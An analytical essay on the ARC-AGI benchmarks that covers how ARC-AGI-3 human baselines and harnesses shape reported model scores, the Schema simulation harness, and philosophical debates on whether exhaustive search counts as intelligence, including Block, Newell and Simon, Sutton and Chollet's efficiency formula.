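About ten members of the public tried each game once, without instructions. For each level, ARC Prize uses the median number of moves among the people who completed it as the baseline. If an even number of people completed the level, it uses the higher of the two middle counts. The baseline was originally the second-best player's count, but ARC Prize found that one lucky early choice could then determine the standard for a level.

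Only people who finish a level affect its baseline, so the baseline does not describe an average player. Fewer people finish the later levels. In the public game bp35, only 2 of 14 players finished, so the slower of the two sets the baseline for the last level. Across all 25 public games, people won 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent.

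As with ARC-AGI-2, the human score of 100 per cent means only that at least two people finished each game. To score 100 per cent, an AI must meet a higher standard by finishing every game in about as few moves as the typical successful player.

### Exploration by search in 2025

In the summer of 2025, before the full launch, ARC Prize held a 30-day contest with three public and three hidden games. The top two entries both used search to explore the games. The winner, StochasticGoose by Tufa Labs, scored 12.58 per cent and completed 18 levels. It used a small neural network that learned during play to predict which actions would change the picture. Blind Squirrel came second with 6.71 per cent. It built a map of the positions it had seen and the moves that connected them.

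Predicting which actions do something can save a lot of moves. Suppose only ten of the 4,096 cells on a board respond to clicks. Of the roughly 17 million two-click sequences, only 100 use just the responsive cells. The player still wouldn't know which of the 100 is right, or what the game is about. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both entries as covering as much of the action space as possible in the hope of winning by chance.

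They still did better than the leading language models, which scored below 1 per cent at launch. The comparison is rough because the preview had only three hidden games, but it suggests that counting moves did not by itself eliminate search, at least when learning guided the search.

### From half a per cent to 100 per cent

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and runs its tools. ARC Prize now reports scores from two kinds of harness separately. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model select notes to carry forward. A provider adapter uses the company's own features for managing memory, such as preserving the model's private reasoning between moves.

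| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% | |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The first two figures come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. The third comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and those for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November figures for the standard harness, the highest of which is 79 per cent for Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 97.72 per cent for that model without naming the harness, but such a high figure presumably comes from an adapter.

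The same list shows that ARC-AGI-2 scores are a poor guide to ARC-AGI-3 scores. Inkling 2 Small, by Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on the grid puzzles and 2.55 per cent on the games, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9 and 72.44 per cent. Different harnesses may explain part of the gap between their game scores.

The rise from March to November is too large to be due to chance. Models may have become better at learning unfamiliar games, or companies may have trained them on many similar ones. Nobody outside the companies can check how much of this training they did.

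Scores also rose in the offline contest, where each entry could run for up to nine hours on one graphics card, without internet access. The best entry in June, a small open model that played by writing and running Python, scored 1.21 per cent. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, which made that entry, won the final contest in December with 72.56 per cent. Frieder, whose agents kept written lists of confirmed and rejected rules, reached 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard.

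### The dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize wanted the official harness to be simple. It argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that a general intelligence would not need people to build support for each new kind of task, and that elaborate harnesses measure their builders' ingenuity. A common setup would also make scores comparable between companies.

OpenAI objected in July that this setup had handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning but kept its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. The model had to work out the game repeatedly from an incomplete record.

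OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of losing it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the amount of text it wrote fell to about a sixth. OpenAI pointed out that its products use both settings and that it trains its models to work this way.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in his reply, ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers could use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less even, but considered this acceptable if the settings and cost are published.

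The distinction is sensible because remembering earlier thoughts isn't knowledge about the games. Human players don't forget their plans after every move, so an adapter that preserves reasoning arguably makes the test conditions more similar for models and people. But a score with an adapter measures the model and adapter together. A company could also tune a general feature on games like these without mentioning the benchmark anywhere in the software.

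GPT-6 Astra's results show how much memory matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7 per cent in the standard harness with maximum effort. TNW also notes that news reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent without mentioning that the harness had changed. In the standard harness, the improvement was smaller but still large, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

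Chollet's rule is harder to apply to harnesses that outside researchers build. ARC Prize hired researchers to develop general harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0 on bp35. ARC Prize concluded that success on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones. But neither game was among the three used for development, so the tr87 result shows a harness helping on a game its builders had not seen.

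### Seeing the board

A model that receives the board as 4,096 numbers may waste moves because it can't make out the layout. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of ls20, where the human baseline is about ten moves. Given only numbers, the model used 200 to 300 moves, repeatedly ran into walls and never reached the goal. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24 moves. When it also got a description of the layout and could write search routines in Python, it needed six.

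Banwait ran each version only once, so the exact numbers mean little, but the difference is large. It seems to conflict with the claim in *ARC-AGI-3* that models' perception and the format of the frames do not limit their performance. The evidence for that claim is the success on tr87, but the Duke harness lets a model process its records with Python, which may be how it overcame a problem with perception.

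Perception is not the whole explanation, however. Banwait's own agent, which analyses the board's geometry before the model sees it, scored 16.53 per cent on the contest's hidden games. Frieder scored more than four times as much with the same language model and the same type of graphics card, so the model's unaided ability to see does not account for the difference.

### Moves cost, but thinking is free

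ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the game. Reasoning, running code and discarding a plan don't count, so an agent can search any number of possibilities outside the game without raising its total. Banwait notes that this rule strongly favours planning over trial and error.

The rule also affects the comparison with people. Human testers had 90 minutes, a suggested limit of 20 minutes per game, and a $5 bonus for each game they won. Trying a move was often quicker for them than working out its result, and they had no particular reason to save moves. A model can spend a long time on each move. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels. This shows that the model needed less interaction with the games, but it doesn't show whether the model needed less thought.

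To search outside the game, an agent needs a copy of it. *Schema* presents a harness, also called Schema, that has a language model write one:

1. The model writes a program that predicts what the board will look like after each move.
2. The harness replays all past moves through the program and lists the wrong predictions, so that the model can correct it.
3. The model chooses a target, such as winning the level or reaching a place where it can test a guess. The harness searches inside the program for moves that lead there.
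4. The harness plays the plan in the real game, one move at a time. It stops as soon as the program makes a wrong prediction, and the model revises the program.

Brute-force search can work well in the third step. A game like ls20 with 100 positions, four rotations and four colours for the symbol, and 50 energy levels would have at most 80,000 states. Trying five moves from each takes 400,000 simulated moves, which is less than half a second at a million moves a second. The same search in the real game, where every action is counted, would score almost nothing.

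A program that models a game's rules can fit everything seen so far and still be wrong, as in the grid puzzles. If an agent in the game ls20 has used each refuelling station once, its history fits both a program in which stations work once and one in which they work repeatedly. A solver can't ask for another demonstration in a grid puzzle, but the agent can return to a station and try it again, which takes a few moves.

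### What the simulation adds

On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool, and 99.2 per cent in Schema. In Schema it won every game and used 57 per cent as many moves as the human baseline. NVIDIA (2026) similarly reported that its own agent system, AVO, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent.

AVO's 100 per cent is also a result on public games, according to Banwait's comparison of systems. Scores on public games are weak evidence about new games, because developers can study the public ones. To demonstrate the problem, ARC Prize released a harness that replays human moves and scores 100 per cent on every public game. Schema's first announcement also favoured high scores, because Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model to rerun games that had scored below 80 and kept the better result for each.

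It is unclear how scores on the public games translate to the hidden ones. *ARC-AGI-3* says the hidden games are much harder, but ARC Prize's testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones, which supports the claim in *ARC-AGI-3* for that model.

*Schema* also tested what each part of the harness contributes, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines:

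| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete harness | 72.9% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Rules in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping at wrong predictions | 52.4% |

With only ten games, differences of a few points between the reduced versions are not meaningful. But removing the search left most of the score intact, so search inside the simulation cannot account for most of what Schema achieved.

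On level 5 of ls20, the version of the harness without search had a program that correctly predicted all 252 recorded moves at the start of the level. The model still had to plan its own route and took 233 moves, compared with 65 with the complete harness. On level 2, using the version that did not stop at wrong predictions, the model assumed that refuelling stations were reusable. It continued for 42 moves after the first sign of a problem, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

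### A shortcut or the ability the test looks for?

This could be called a shortcut because the move count was supposed to penalise brute force. With Schema, an agent can try hundreds of thousands of sequences, but only the moves in the one it plays count. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the agent planned with insight or by exhaustive search.

But Schema's search depends on a program that the agent had to write from what it learned in the game. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test four abilities: exploring, building a model that predicts what will happen, setting goals, and planning. Writing and correcting the program is a clear example of building a model. If ARC Prize published the rules of every game, a simple search program could play many of them well without learning anything. The games are difficult because the rules are hidden, and search can't discover them by itself.

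For this reason, an agent that searches inside a learned simulation is mostly using the ability the test is meant to measure. The fourth premise still needs correcting, because counting moves prevents blind trial and error in the game but not blind planning once an agent knows the rules.

A more serious objection is that some of the credit belongs to the people who designed Schema's cycle of writing, checking, searching and stopping. Chollet's rule excludes harnesses made to solve the benchmark, but Schema also helps outside ARC-AGI-3. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 19 of 21 public games with Schema and 11 with a basic harness. At maximum effort, it won 21 with Schema and 19 with the basic harness, so Schema helped much less.

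ARC Prize observed something similar when it tested GPT-6 Astra on hidden games without Schema. The model wrote down the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. It did this without instructions from a harness, although OpenAI may have trained it on tasks that reward the same behavior.

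## Whether success by exhaustive search shows intelligence

Suppose a solver gets every ARC-AGI task right by trying all the programs it can write. Chollet and colleagues say this "would not represent true intelligence", because intelligence means finding a solution efficiently. Their conclusion follows from including efficiency in the definition. Anyone who thinks solving the tasks is what matters can reject that definition, so the claim that a brute-force solver isn't intelligent needs a separate argument.

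Another objection is that the standard for intelligence keeps moving. Chollet quotes Pamela McCorduck's remark that whenever someone got a computer to do something like play good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking. He replies that the objection confuses a process, the researchers' intelligence, with its product, the program. His reply assumes that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it gets its results, a view the philosopher Ned Block defended in 1981.

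### Block's conversation machine

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Some philosophers and AI researchers thought that being able to reply sensibly to anything the judge might type was enough for intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a machine that has this ability but no intelligence.

Its programmers first list every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one side's remarks all make sense. To give that side a definite personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works as follows:

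1. The judge types a sentence.
2. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The judge types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth.
4. The machine repeats this until the hour is up.

Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it on the list. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. The man copies the first grandmaster's moves against the second, and the second's replies against the first. He plays brilliant chess on both boards, but the games are no evidence of his own ability.

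One objection is that people build every machine, so no machine could count as intelligent. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would work out its own answers, so the intelligence would belong to the machine.

An enumerator that tries every chain of primitives works out its own answers, so Block's complaint about borrowed intelligence applies to a table of ARC-AGI solutions but not to the enumerator. His other reason does apply. He says his lookup machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had come about by a cosmic accident, because its processing is so elementary, and trying candidates in a fixed order is elementary too. But Block admits he can't say what "richness" of processing intelligence requires, so his argument gives no clear test for where an enumerator falls short.

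*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, reveals its lack of intelligence. Block had already considered one such sign in its behaviour, that it can't discuss news from after the list was made. He answered that an intelligent castaway couldn't discuss that news either.

Block's argument means that a benchmark score is evidence of intelligence only if we know or assume something about the method behind it. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) applies this point to ARC-AGI with a hypothetical case in which developers generate every grid pattern that fits the constraints and have people label the ones that make sense. A high score would then largely reflect the labellers' intelligence. The paper calls this plausible, but there are far too many possible grids for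 anyone to generate and label them all.

### Whether the size of the table matters

Block's machine has the same problem. He estimates that there are about 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That makes 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing only one reply to each remark would reduce the number, but 50 remarks from the judge would still produce 10^750 branches.

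Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair answer to philosophers who define intelligence as a capacity for sensible behaviour. Benchmark designers, however, only want to know what a high score shows about systems that people can build. Nobody can build a table too big for the universe, so its possibility doesn't weaken what they infer from a high score.

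In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson treats the resources a program needs as part of the question. He points out that a finite table could store every possible conversation up to a given length, so a program that passes the Turing test exists in principle. Anyone who thinks computers can't pass must therefore argue that passing would take too much time or memory. Aaronson focuses on how fast these requirements grow. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, whereas an efficient program's requirements might grow only with the square or cube of the length.

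*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes the multiplication tables that children learn as lookup tables, which save computation by using memory. A child who knows the 100 products of single digits and the written method can multiply numbers of any length. A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need about 10^20 entries, which nobody could memorise, so we can infer that a child who reliably multiplies ten-digit numbers knows a method.

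Some critics of thought experiments like Block's make the same inference about conversation. They say that a compact, efficient program could pass the Turing test only if it contained abstract concepts and ways of learning and reasoning, since we couldn't otherwise explain its small size. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but is reluctant to conclude that efficiency is what separates machines that think from machines that don't. The inference doesn't require that conclusion, because efficiency can be evidence of understanding without being the same as understanding.

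The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested adding an efficiency condition to the definition, so that a system counts as intelligent only if it avoids exponential growth. Block replies that this concedes his main point, that internal processing matters. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If a system must avoid exponential growth altogether, people may fail, because human thinking may only cope with problems up to a certain size. If it only has to postpone the growth for long enough, a cleverly compressed version of his table might pass. The ambiguity is a serious problem for a definition with a sharp boundary, but less so for comparing two solvers, since one can postpone the growth longer than the other.

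### Intelligence as keeping the search small

Dennett's suggestion drew on the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research. Their 1976 paper *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* describes solving a problem as generating candidates until one passes a test. In their view, a system shows intelligence to the extent that it generates the right candidates early, and the purpose of intelligence is to keep the number of candidates from growing out of control.

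To solve 7x + 3 = 4x + 18 by exhaustive search, a solver could try one number after another until both sides match. A better solver compares the equation with the form it needs, "x = a number", and removes the differences. It subtracts 4x from both sides, then 3, and divides by 3 to get x = 5. This solver also generates a series of equations, but each step brings it closer to the answer.

On this view, search is a normal part of intelligence. But Newell and Simon warn that the amount of search doesn't measure intelligence. In their account, a solver without enough intelligence would need a lot of search, but one that knows what to do can go straight to the answer. Chess programs of the time could examine a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred. Newell and Simon attribute much of a master's skill to about 50,000 stored patterns, which suggest good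 moves. Pfister and Jud argue that o3 succeeded on ARC-AGI-1 by brute force, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* denies it. On Newell and Simon's account, this becomes a question of degree.

A better description of a problem can make search unnecessary. For example, cutting two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard leaves 62 squares. To find out whether 31 tiles can cover them, with each tile covering two neighbouring squares, a solver could try every arrangement. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each tile covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement works.

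Newell and Simon would rate a system highly if it discovered this argument. If a programmer had told the system to count colours, however, most of the credit would belong to the programmer. Newell and Simon credit a solver for using knowledge, so Chollet's question about where the knowledge came from has to be asked separately.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that AI researchers have relied too much on human knowledge. Building it into a system is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it overtake the systems built on human knowledge. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to improve indefinitely with more computing.

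Sutton gives the example of a 1970s speech-recognition competition, in which statistical methods that did much more computation beat entrants that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. He also warns against building in simple ideas about space, objects, agents or symmetries, which closely resemble the priors Chollet listed for ARC-AGI. He wants systems that "can discover like we can" rather than ones that contain what people have discovered.

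The history of ARC-AGI supports him in part. Trained models overtook programs with hand-written languages by learning from large amounts of data. Blind search did not keep up on ARC-AGI-2.

Someone can accept Sutton's claim about which methods win without agreeing that every winning method is intelligent. That conclusion also requires assuming that only results count. Chollet accepts results as the right measure when the task itself is the goal. A player who wants the best chess move doesn't need to care how a program found it. But solutions to ARC-AGI puzzles are valuable mainly as evidence of what else a system can do, and the method affects how good that evidence is.

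### Deep Blue

Chess had long served as a "representative measure of both human and computer intelligence", a phrase quoted in *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019). In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon argued that brute force would produce a weak player at best, according to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025). Newell and Simon also considered it unpromising, though they knew of no theoretical reason it couldn't work. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which evaluated 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Learning to Play* (2026) says that people rightly called this a success of brute force.

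Deep Blue typically looked six to eight moves ahead. With about 35 legal moves at each turn, there are about 3 × 10^18 ways for each player to make six moves. Checking them all would have taken Deep Blue more than 500 years. Chess programs avoid most of this work with alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already examined. In the best case, this leaves about 4 billion positions, which Deep Blue could check in less than 20 seconds. But the best case requires examining the strongest moves first, so the saving depends on some knowledge of which moves are good.

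The machine also needed a way to judge the positions it reached. *Learning to Play* reports that the machine's evaluation had 8,000 parts, with weights tuned on a database of master games, and that the machine had a database of endgames with five or six pieces. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes a stage when the machine already had powerful hardware but a poor evaluation, and lost to a program on an ordinary home computer. It concludes that processing power can't make up for a weak evaluation.

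Deep Blue refuted the prediction that machines couldn't play great chess through huge searches, but its search wasn't exhaustive. By Newell and Simon's account, it deserves some credit for selecting and judging positions, though far less than a grandmaster who needs to search only a hundred branches. Chollet would give most of that credit to its engineers. If only results count, Deep Blue was the better player in its 1997 match against Kasparov.

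The more useful difference between these views is over what should happen in a harder game. Go has far more possible continuations than chess, and *ARC-AGI 2025* notes that search with hand-written rules could not compete with the best human players. The breakthrough came with AlphaGo, which used neural networks to guide its search. Sutton rightly counts Go as another victory for search and learning, but the result also supports Newell and Simon, because the learning made the search more selective.

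### Ten candidates and ten billion

Two solvers can give identical answers on a set of tasks even if one finds each answer after trying ten candidates and the other after trying ten billion. At a million candidates per second, the larger search takes nearly three hours per task.

If only results count, the two solvers are equal so far. By Newell and Simon's account, the first is more intelligent, provided that its search is short because of what it knows about the problem and not because of luck. Block would want to examine how both work, because the first might just have the answers stored near the top of a list.

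Suppose the tasks take five steps in a language of 100 primitives, which gives 10^10 possible chains. The second solver tries them all. The first uses the task to rule out most choices, leaving an average of about 1.6 at each step. If it can keep doing this on longer tasks, the numbers change as follows:

| Steps | First solver | Second solver | Second solver's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10^10 | 2.8 hours |
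| 6 | 16 | 10^12 | 12 days |
| 10 | 100 | 10^20 | 3 million years |

With any realistic time limit, the second solver soon stops giving answers while the first continues, so someone who sees only the answers can tell them apart. Cheaper computing, which Sutton relies on, helps the second solver only slowly. If computing power doubled every two years, that solver would gain one step about every 13 years. Sutton's argument gives more reason to expect progress from a solver that learns which candidates to try than from the second solver.

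A solver that tests ten billion programs is also more likely to make mistakes than one that tests ten. Suppose each wrong program has a one-in-ten-billion chance of fitting the demonstrations by accident. The chance that at least one will fit is 63 per cent among ten billion wrong programs, compared with one in a billion among ten.

The gap can be even larger when a problem has a simple overall pattern. Aaronson gives the example of putting pigeons into holes, at most one per hole, when there is one more pigeon than there are holes. With eight pigeons and seven holes, a program that tries every assignment fails 5.8 million times, which takes about six seconds at a million tries a second. With 21 pigeons and 20 holes, it would take about 66 trillion years at the same rate. A solver that compares the number of pigeons with the number of holes can determine immediately that the task is impossible.

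But the first solver's advantage depends on why it needed only ten candidates. If it relied on memories of similar tasks, it could fail on an unfamiliar five-step task, while the enumerator would still find a fitting program within three hours. Harder tasks of a familiar kind therefore may not distinguish memory from a more general ability. Pfister and Jud write that existing skills can substitute for intelligence as long as all the conditions are known, so only unfamiliar conditions can show which of the two a solver has.

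## Scoring efficiency instead of success

A benchmark can score the resources a solver used to reach its answers as well as the answers. In 2019, Chollet defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". He offered this as a useful basis for building tests, not as the only correct definition.

A system is efficient in this sense if it learns a lot from little information, no matter how long it computes. This matters for brute-force search.

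### The formula

Chollet separates the system that learns from the program it produces. A solver that studies an ARC task and writes a solution is the "intelligent system", and the solution is a "skill program". Skill belongs to the program, and intelligence to the system that produced it. The system's intelligence is:

```
the average, over all tasks in the scope, of

    ω × θ × (the sum, over curricula C, of  p(C) × GD / (P + E))
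```

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Scope | The set of tasks over which researchers compare systems |
| ω, task value | How much it matters to solve this task. A measure of human-like intelligence gives no value to tasks that are irrelevant to people |
| θ, skill threshold | The level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| C, curriculum | The examples and feedback that the system learns from, with probability p(C). The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the threshold |
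| GD, generalization difficulty | How far the solution goes beyond what the training examples required |
| P, priors | The share of the solution that the system contains at the start |
| E, experience | The share that the training examples supply |

In an ARC-AGI task, the demonstrations are the curriculum.

### A worked example

Generalization difficulty compares two programs. TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and Sol is the shortest one that reaches the threshold on the test. H(Sol) is the description length of Sol, and H(Sol | TrainSol) is the length of the shortest program that produces Sol when it gets TrainSol as input:

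```
GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)
```

In the earlier 2-by-2 puzzle, each output fills the grid with the input's one colour other than black. The coloured cell is in the left column in every demonstration but in the right column in the test. Suppose the shortest program that fits the demonstrations reads only the left column and is 30 bits long, while the intended program reads the whole grid and is 40 bits long. If turning the first program into the second takes 10 bits, the generalization difficulty is 10/40, or 0.25.

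If one demonstration had its coloured cell on the right, the left-column program would no longer fit. The shortest fitting program might then be the intended one, and the generalization difficulty would be zero because that program would need no changes.

The full formula uses a developer-aware version, which also takes the system's initial code as input, so anything the developers built in doesn't count as generalization. The table compares two solvers on the same puzzle, using invented lengths. The second solver has a primitive that finds the non-black colour. Both solvers always succeed, ω and θ are 1, and the demonstrations supply as much information as the shortest fitting program.

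| | Plain solver | Solver with the primitive |
|---|---|---|
| Bits of the solution missing at the start | 28 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Bits still missing after the demonstrations | 8 | 4 |
| Priors | 12/40 = 0.3 | 28/40 = 0.7 |
| Experience | 20/40 = 0.5 | 8/40 = 0.2 |
| Generalization difficulty | 8/40 = 0.2 | 4/40 = 0.1 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The built-in primitive lowers the second solver's score because it adds to the solver's priors and leaves less generalization to do. A system that already contains the whole solution scores zero. Knowledge unrelated to the task barely lowers the score, because only information about the solution counts as a prior.

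### An exhaustive searcher in the formula

Suppose an enumerator tries every program in order of length and returns the first one that fits the demonstrations. If its language is simple, its priors are low. It has learned nothing from other tasks, so its only experience is the demonstrations, which every solver gets. The formula doesn't include computing time, so the denominator is the same whether the search takes a second or a billion years.

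The enumerator still scores practically zero because the program it returns is TrainSol. On a task with high generalization difficulty, TrainSol fails the test, so the task adds nothing to the score. If TrainSol passes, the task's generalization difficulty is zero by definition, so it adds nothing either. On a benchmark where TrainSol passes every test, the enumerator could solve every task and still have no intelligence by this measure.

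But this penalises the enumerator for choosing the shortest program, not for searching exhaustively. Another enumerator could collect every program that fits and choose among them in a better way. If it picked the intended program in the 2-by-2 puzzle, it could score 0.25, the same as the plain solver, however much computing it used.

The 2019 formula therefore doesn't support the later claim that brute force fails because it wastes computation. That claim uses a different kind of efficiency. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources".

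Chollet did suggest that the formula could also count the computing needed to find or run a program, the time, the energy, or the risk to the learner. He left the details to others, and how researchers count these greatly affects the scores. Suppose the plain solver tests 2^28 candidates, one for every way of filling in its 28 missing bits, while a guided solver with the same priors tests about a thousand. If the denominator also includes the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by 40 like the other terms, the plain solver scores 0.13 and the guided solver scores 0.19. Dividing by the number of candidates instead would make the guided solver's score about 270,000 times as high as the plain solver's.

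### Quantities that nobody can compute

No program can calculate H for every possible string. Proving that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does, including those that never stop. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no computable function can even approximate H to within a fixed error.

Gurevich also objects that generalization difficulty depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters a description length by at most a constant, but that constant can greatly change a ratio of two lengths. In Gurevich's example, the ratio is 1/100 in one language. In another, both lengths are a million bits longer, and the ratio is almost 1. A million bits is extreme, but smaller constants also matter when programs are short. If both lengths in the 2-by-2 example grew by 40 bits, the ratio would rise from 0.25 to 0.63.

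Gurevich accepts that researchers could agree on one language. In a small DSL whose programs always stop, they could find the shortest program by enumeration, given enough time. The results would hold only for that language.

In practice, benchmark designers try to hold these quantities constant instead of measuring them. ARC-AGI gives every solver the same demonstrations, assumes only Core Knowledge, and uses new tasks so that solvers must generalize. Chollet admitted in 2019 that he had not quantified the generalization difficulty of any task, but he hoped to estimate it from how well people did.

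He also suggested a more direct test, in which a solver could keep asking for new test inputs and get feedback on each answer. The solver's score would depend on how much feedback it needed before its answers were reliably correct. The action count in ARC-AGI-3 is similar to this measure.

### What the practical measures count

Researchers now use at least four measures of efficiency, and each leaves something out.

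| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per task | The price of running the system on the test | Earlier training |
| Computing cap | Whether the system finishes on fixed hardware in a fixed time | Earlier training, and any saving below the cap |
| Action count | Moves in the game | Thinking and earlier training |
| Training data | The examples a system learned from | Computing and hand-written knowledge |

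A cap on cost per task limits blind search, but processor time is cheap. Case and Danger put the cost of 30 processor-seconds at $0.000035. At that price, a search that runs a million programs a second could try about 7 × 10^13 programs for the $83 per task that ARC Prize allows commercial models. That covers every six-step chain in a language of 150 primitives, but only 4 per cent of the seven-step chains.

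A computing cap makes efficiency an entry requirement. AlexNot finished the contest's tasks in under five minutes but got no credit for the unused hours. Teams do benefit from fitting a better model into the same hardware. Frieder fit in a model that originally had 176 billion weights, but the cap didn't count the computing used beforehand to compress and retrain it.

The action count is closest to Chollet's notion of experience. GPT-6 Astra used on average 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the human baseline, although ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could win the games.

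Measured in money, the comparison favours humans instead. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817. At most 110 of the benchmark's games are hidden, so the run cost at least $170 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. It also estimates that the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain activity would cost 0.067 cents per game, but that figure isn't comparable with Astra's bill, which covers much more than electricity.

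Spending less on each step can also raise the total cost. In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 per cent for $49,791 with its reasoning effort set to "none", and 62.7 per cent for $26,098 at maximum effort. The most likely reason is that the model wasted fewer moves when it reasoned longer about each one.

### The 67-cent transformer

Vakde's small transformer scored 44 per cent on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and cost 67 cents to train and run, or 0.17 cents for each of the 400 tasks. The table compares it with two other cheap models, using figures from *reasoning for a tenth of a cent*, a newsletter article about the company Pathway's model BDH-CQ. Pathway supplied material for the article.

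| System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | 0.17 cents, with training |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 34.2% | 0.8 cents |
| BDH-CQ | 29.5% | 0.07 cents |

The transformer has the highest score, and BDH-CQ has the lowest cost. OpenAI's o3, if added, would have both the highest score, at 87.5 per cent, and the highest cost, at an estimated $3,460 per task. CompressARC would come first if the systems were ranked by how little training data they use, because it learns only from the puzzle it is solving. ARC Prize gives its score as roughly 20 to 34 per cent.

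Chollet would not accept most of these comparisons. He wrote that researchers can't meaningfully compare efficiency between systems that reach very different levels of skill, so they should fix a threshold and compare what each system needs to reach it. The transformer and the Tiny Recursive Model, which scored 44 and 45 per cent, come close to meeting this condition. Vakde's earlier post, *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, describes a $2 model as 333 times cheaper than the Tiny Recursive Model, which implies that the Tiny Recursive Model cost about $670. The 67-cent transformer gets nearly the same result for about a thousandth of that cost.

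A model's size is also a poor substitute for its cost. Vakde objects to calling the Tiny Recursive Model a seven-million-weight network, because training also adjusts more than 100 million weights in a part that resembles a lookup table.

The figure of 0.17 cents also depends on solving many tasks together. The transformer trains on all of them at once, so someone with a single puzzle would have to pay most of the 67 cents. When Vakde trained it on each task separately, its score fell to 20 per cent. Vakde now reports the total cost of training and testing instead of the cost per task.

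### Falling prices and missing bills

The dollar cost of running a system can change while the system stays the same. OpenAI cut its prices by 80 per cent in July 2026, so a run of GPT-5.6 Luna that had cost five dollars now cost one. The model became five times as efficient when measured by cost per task, although it still solved puzzles the same way.

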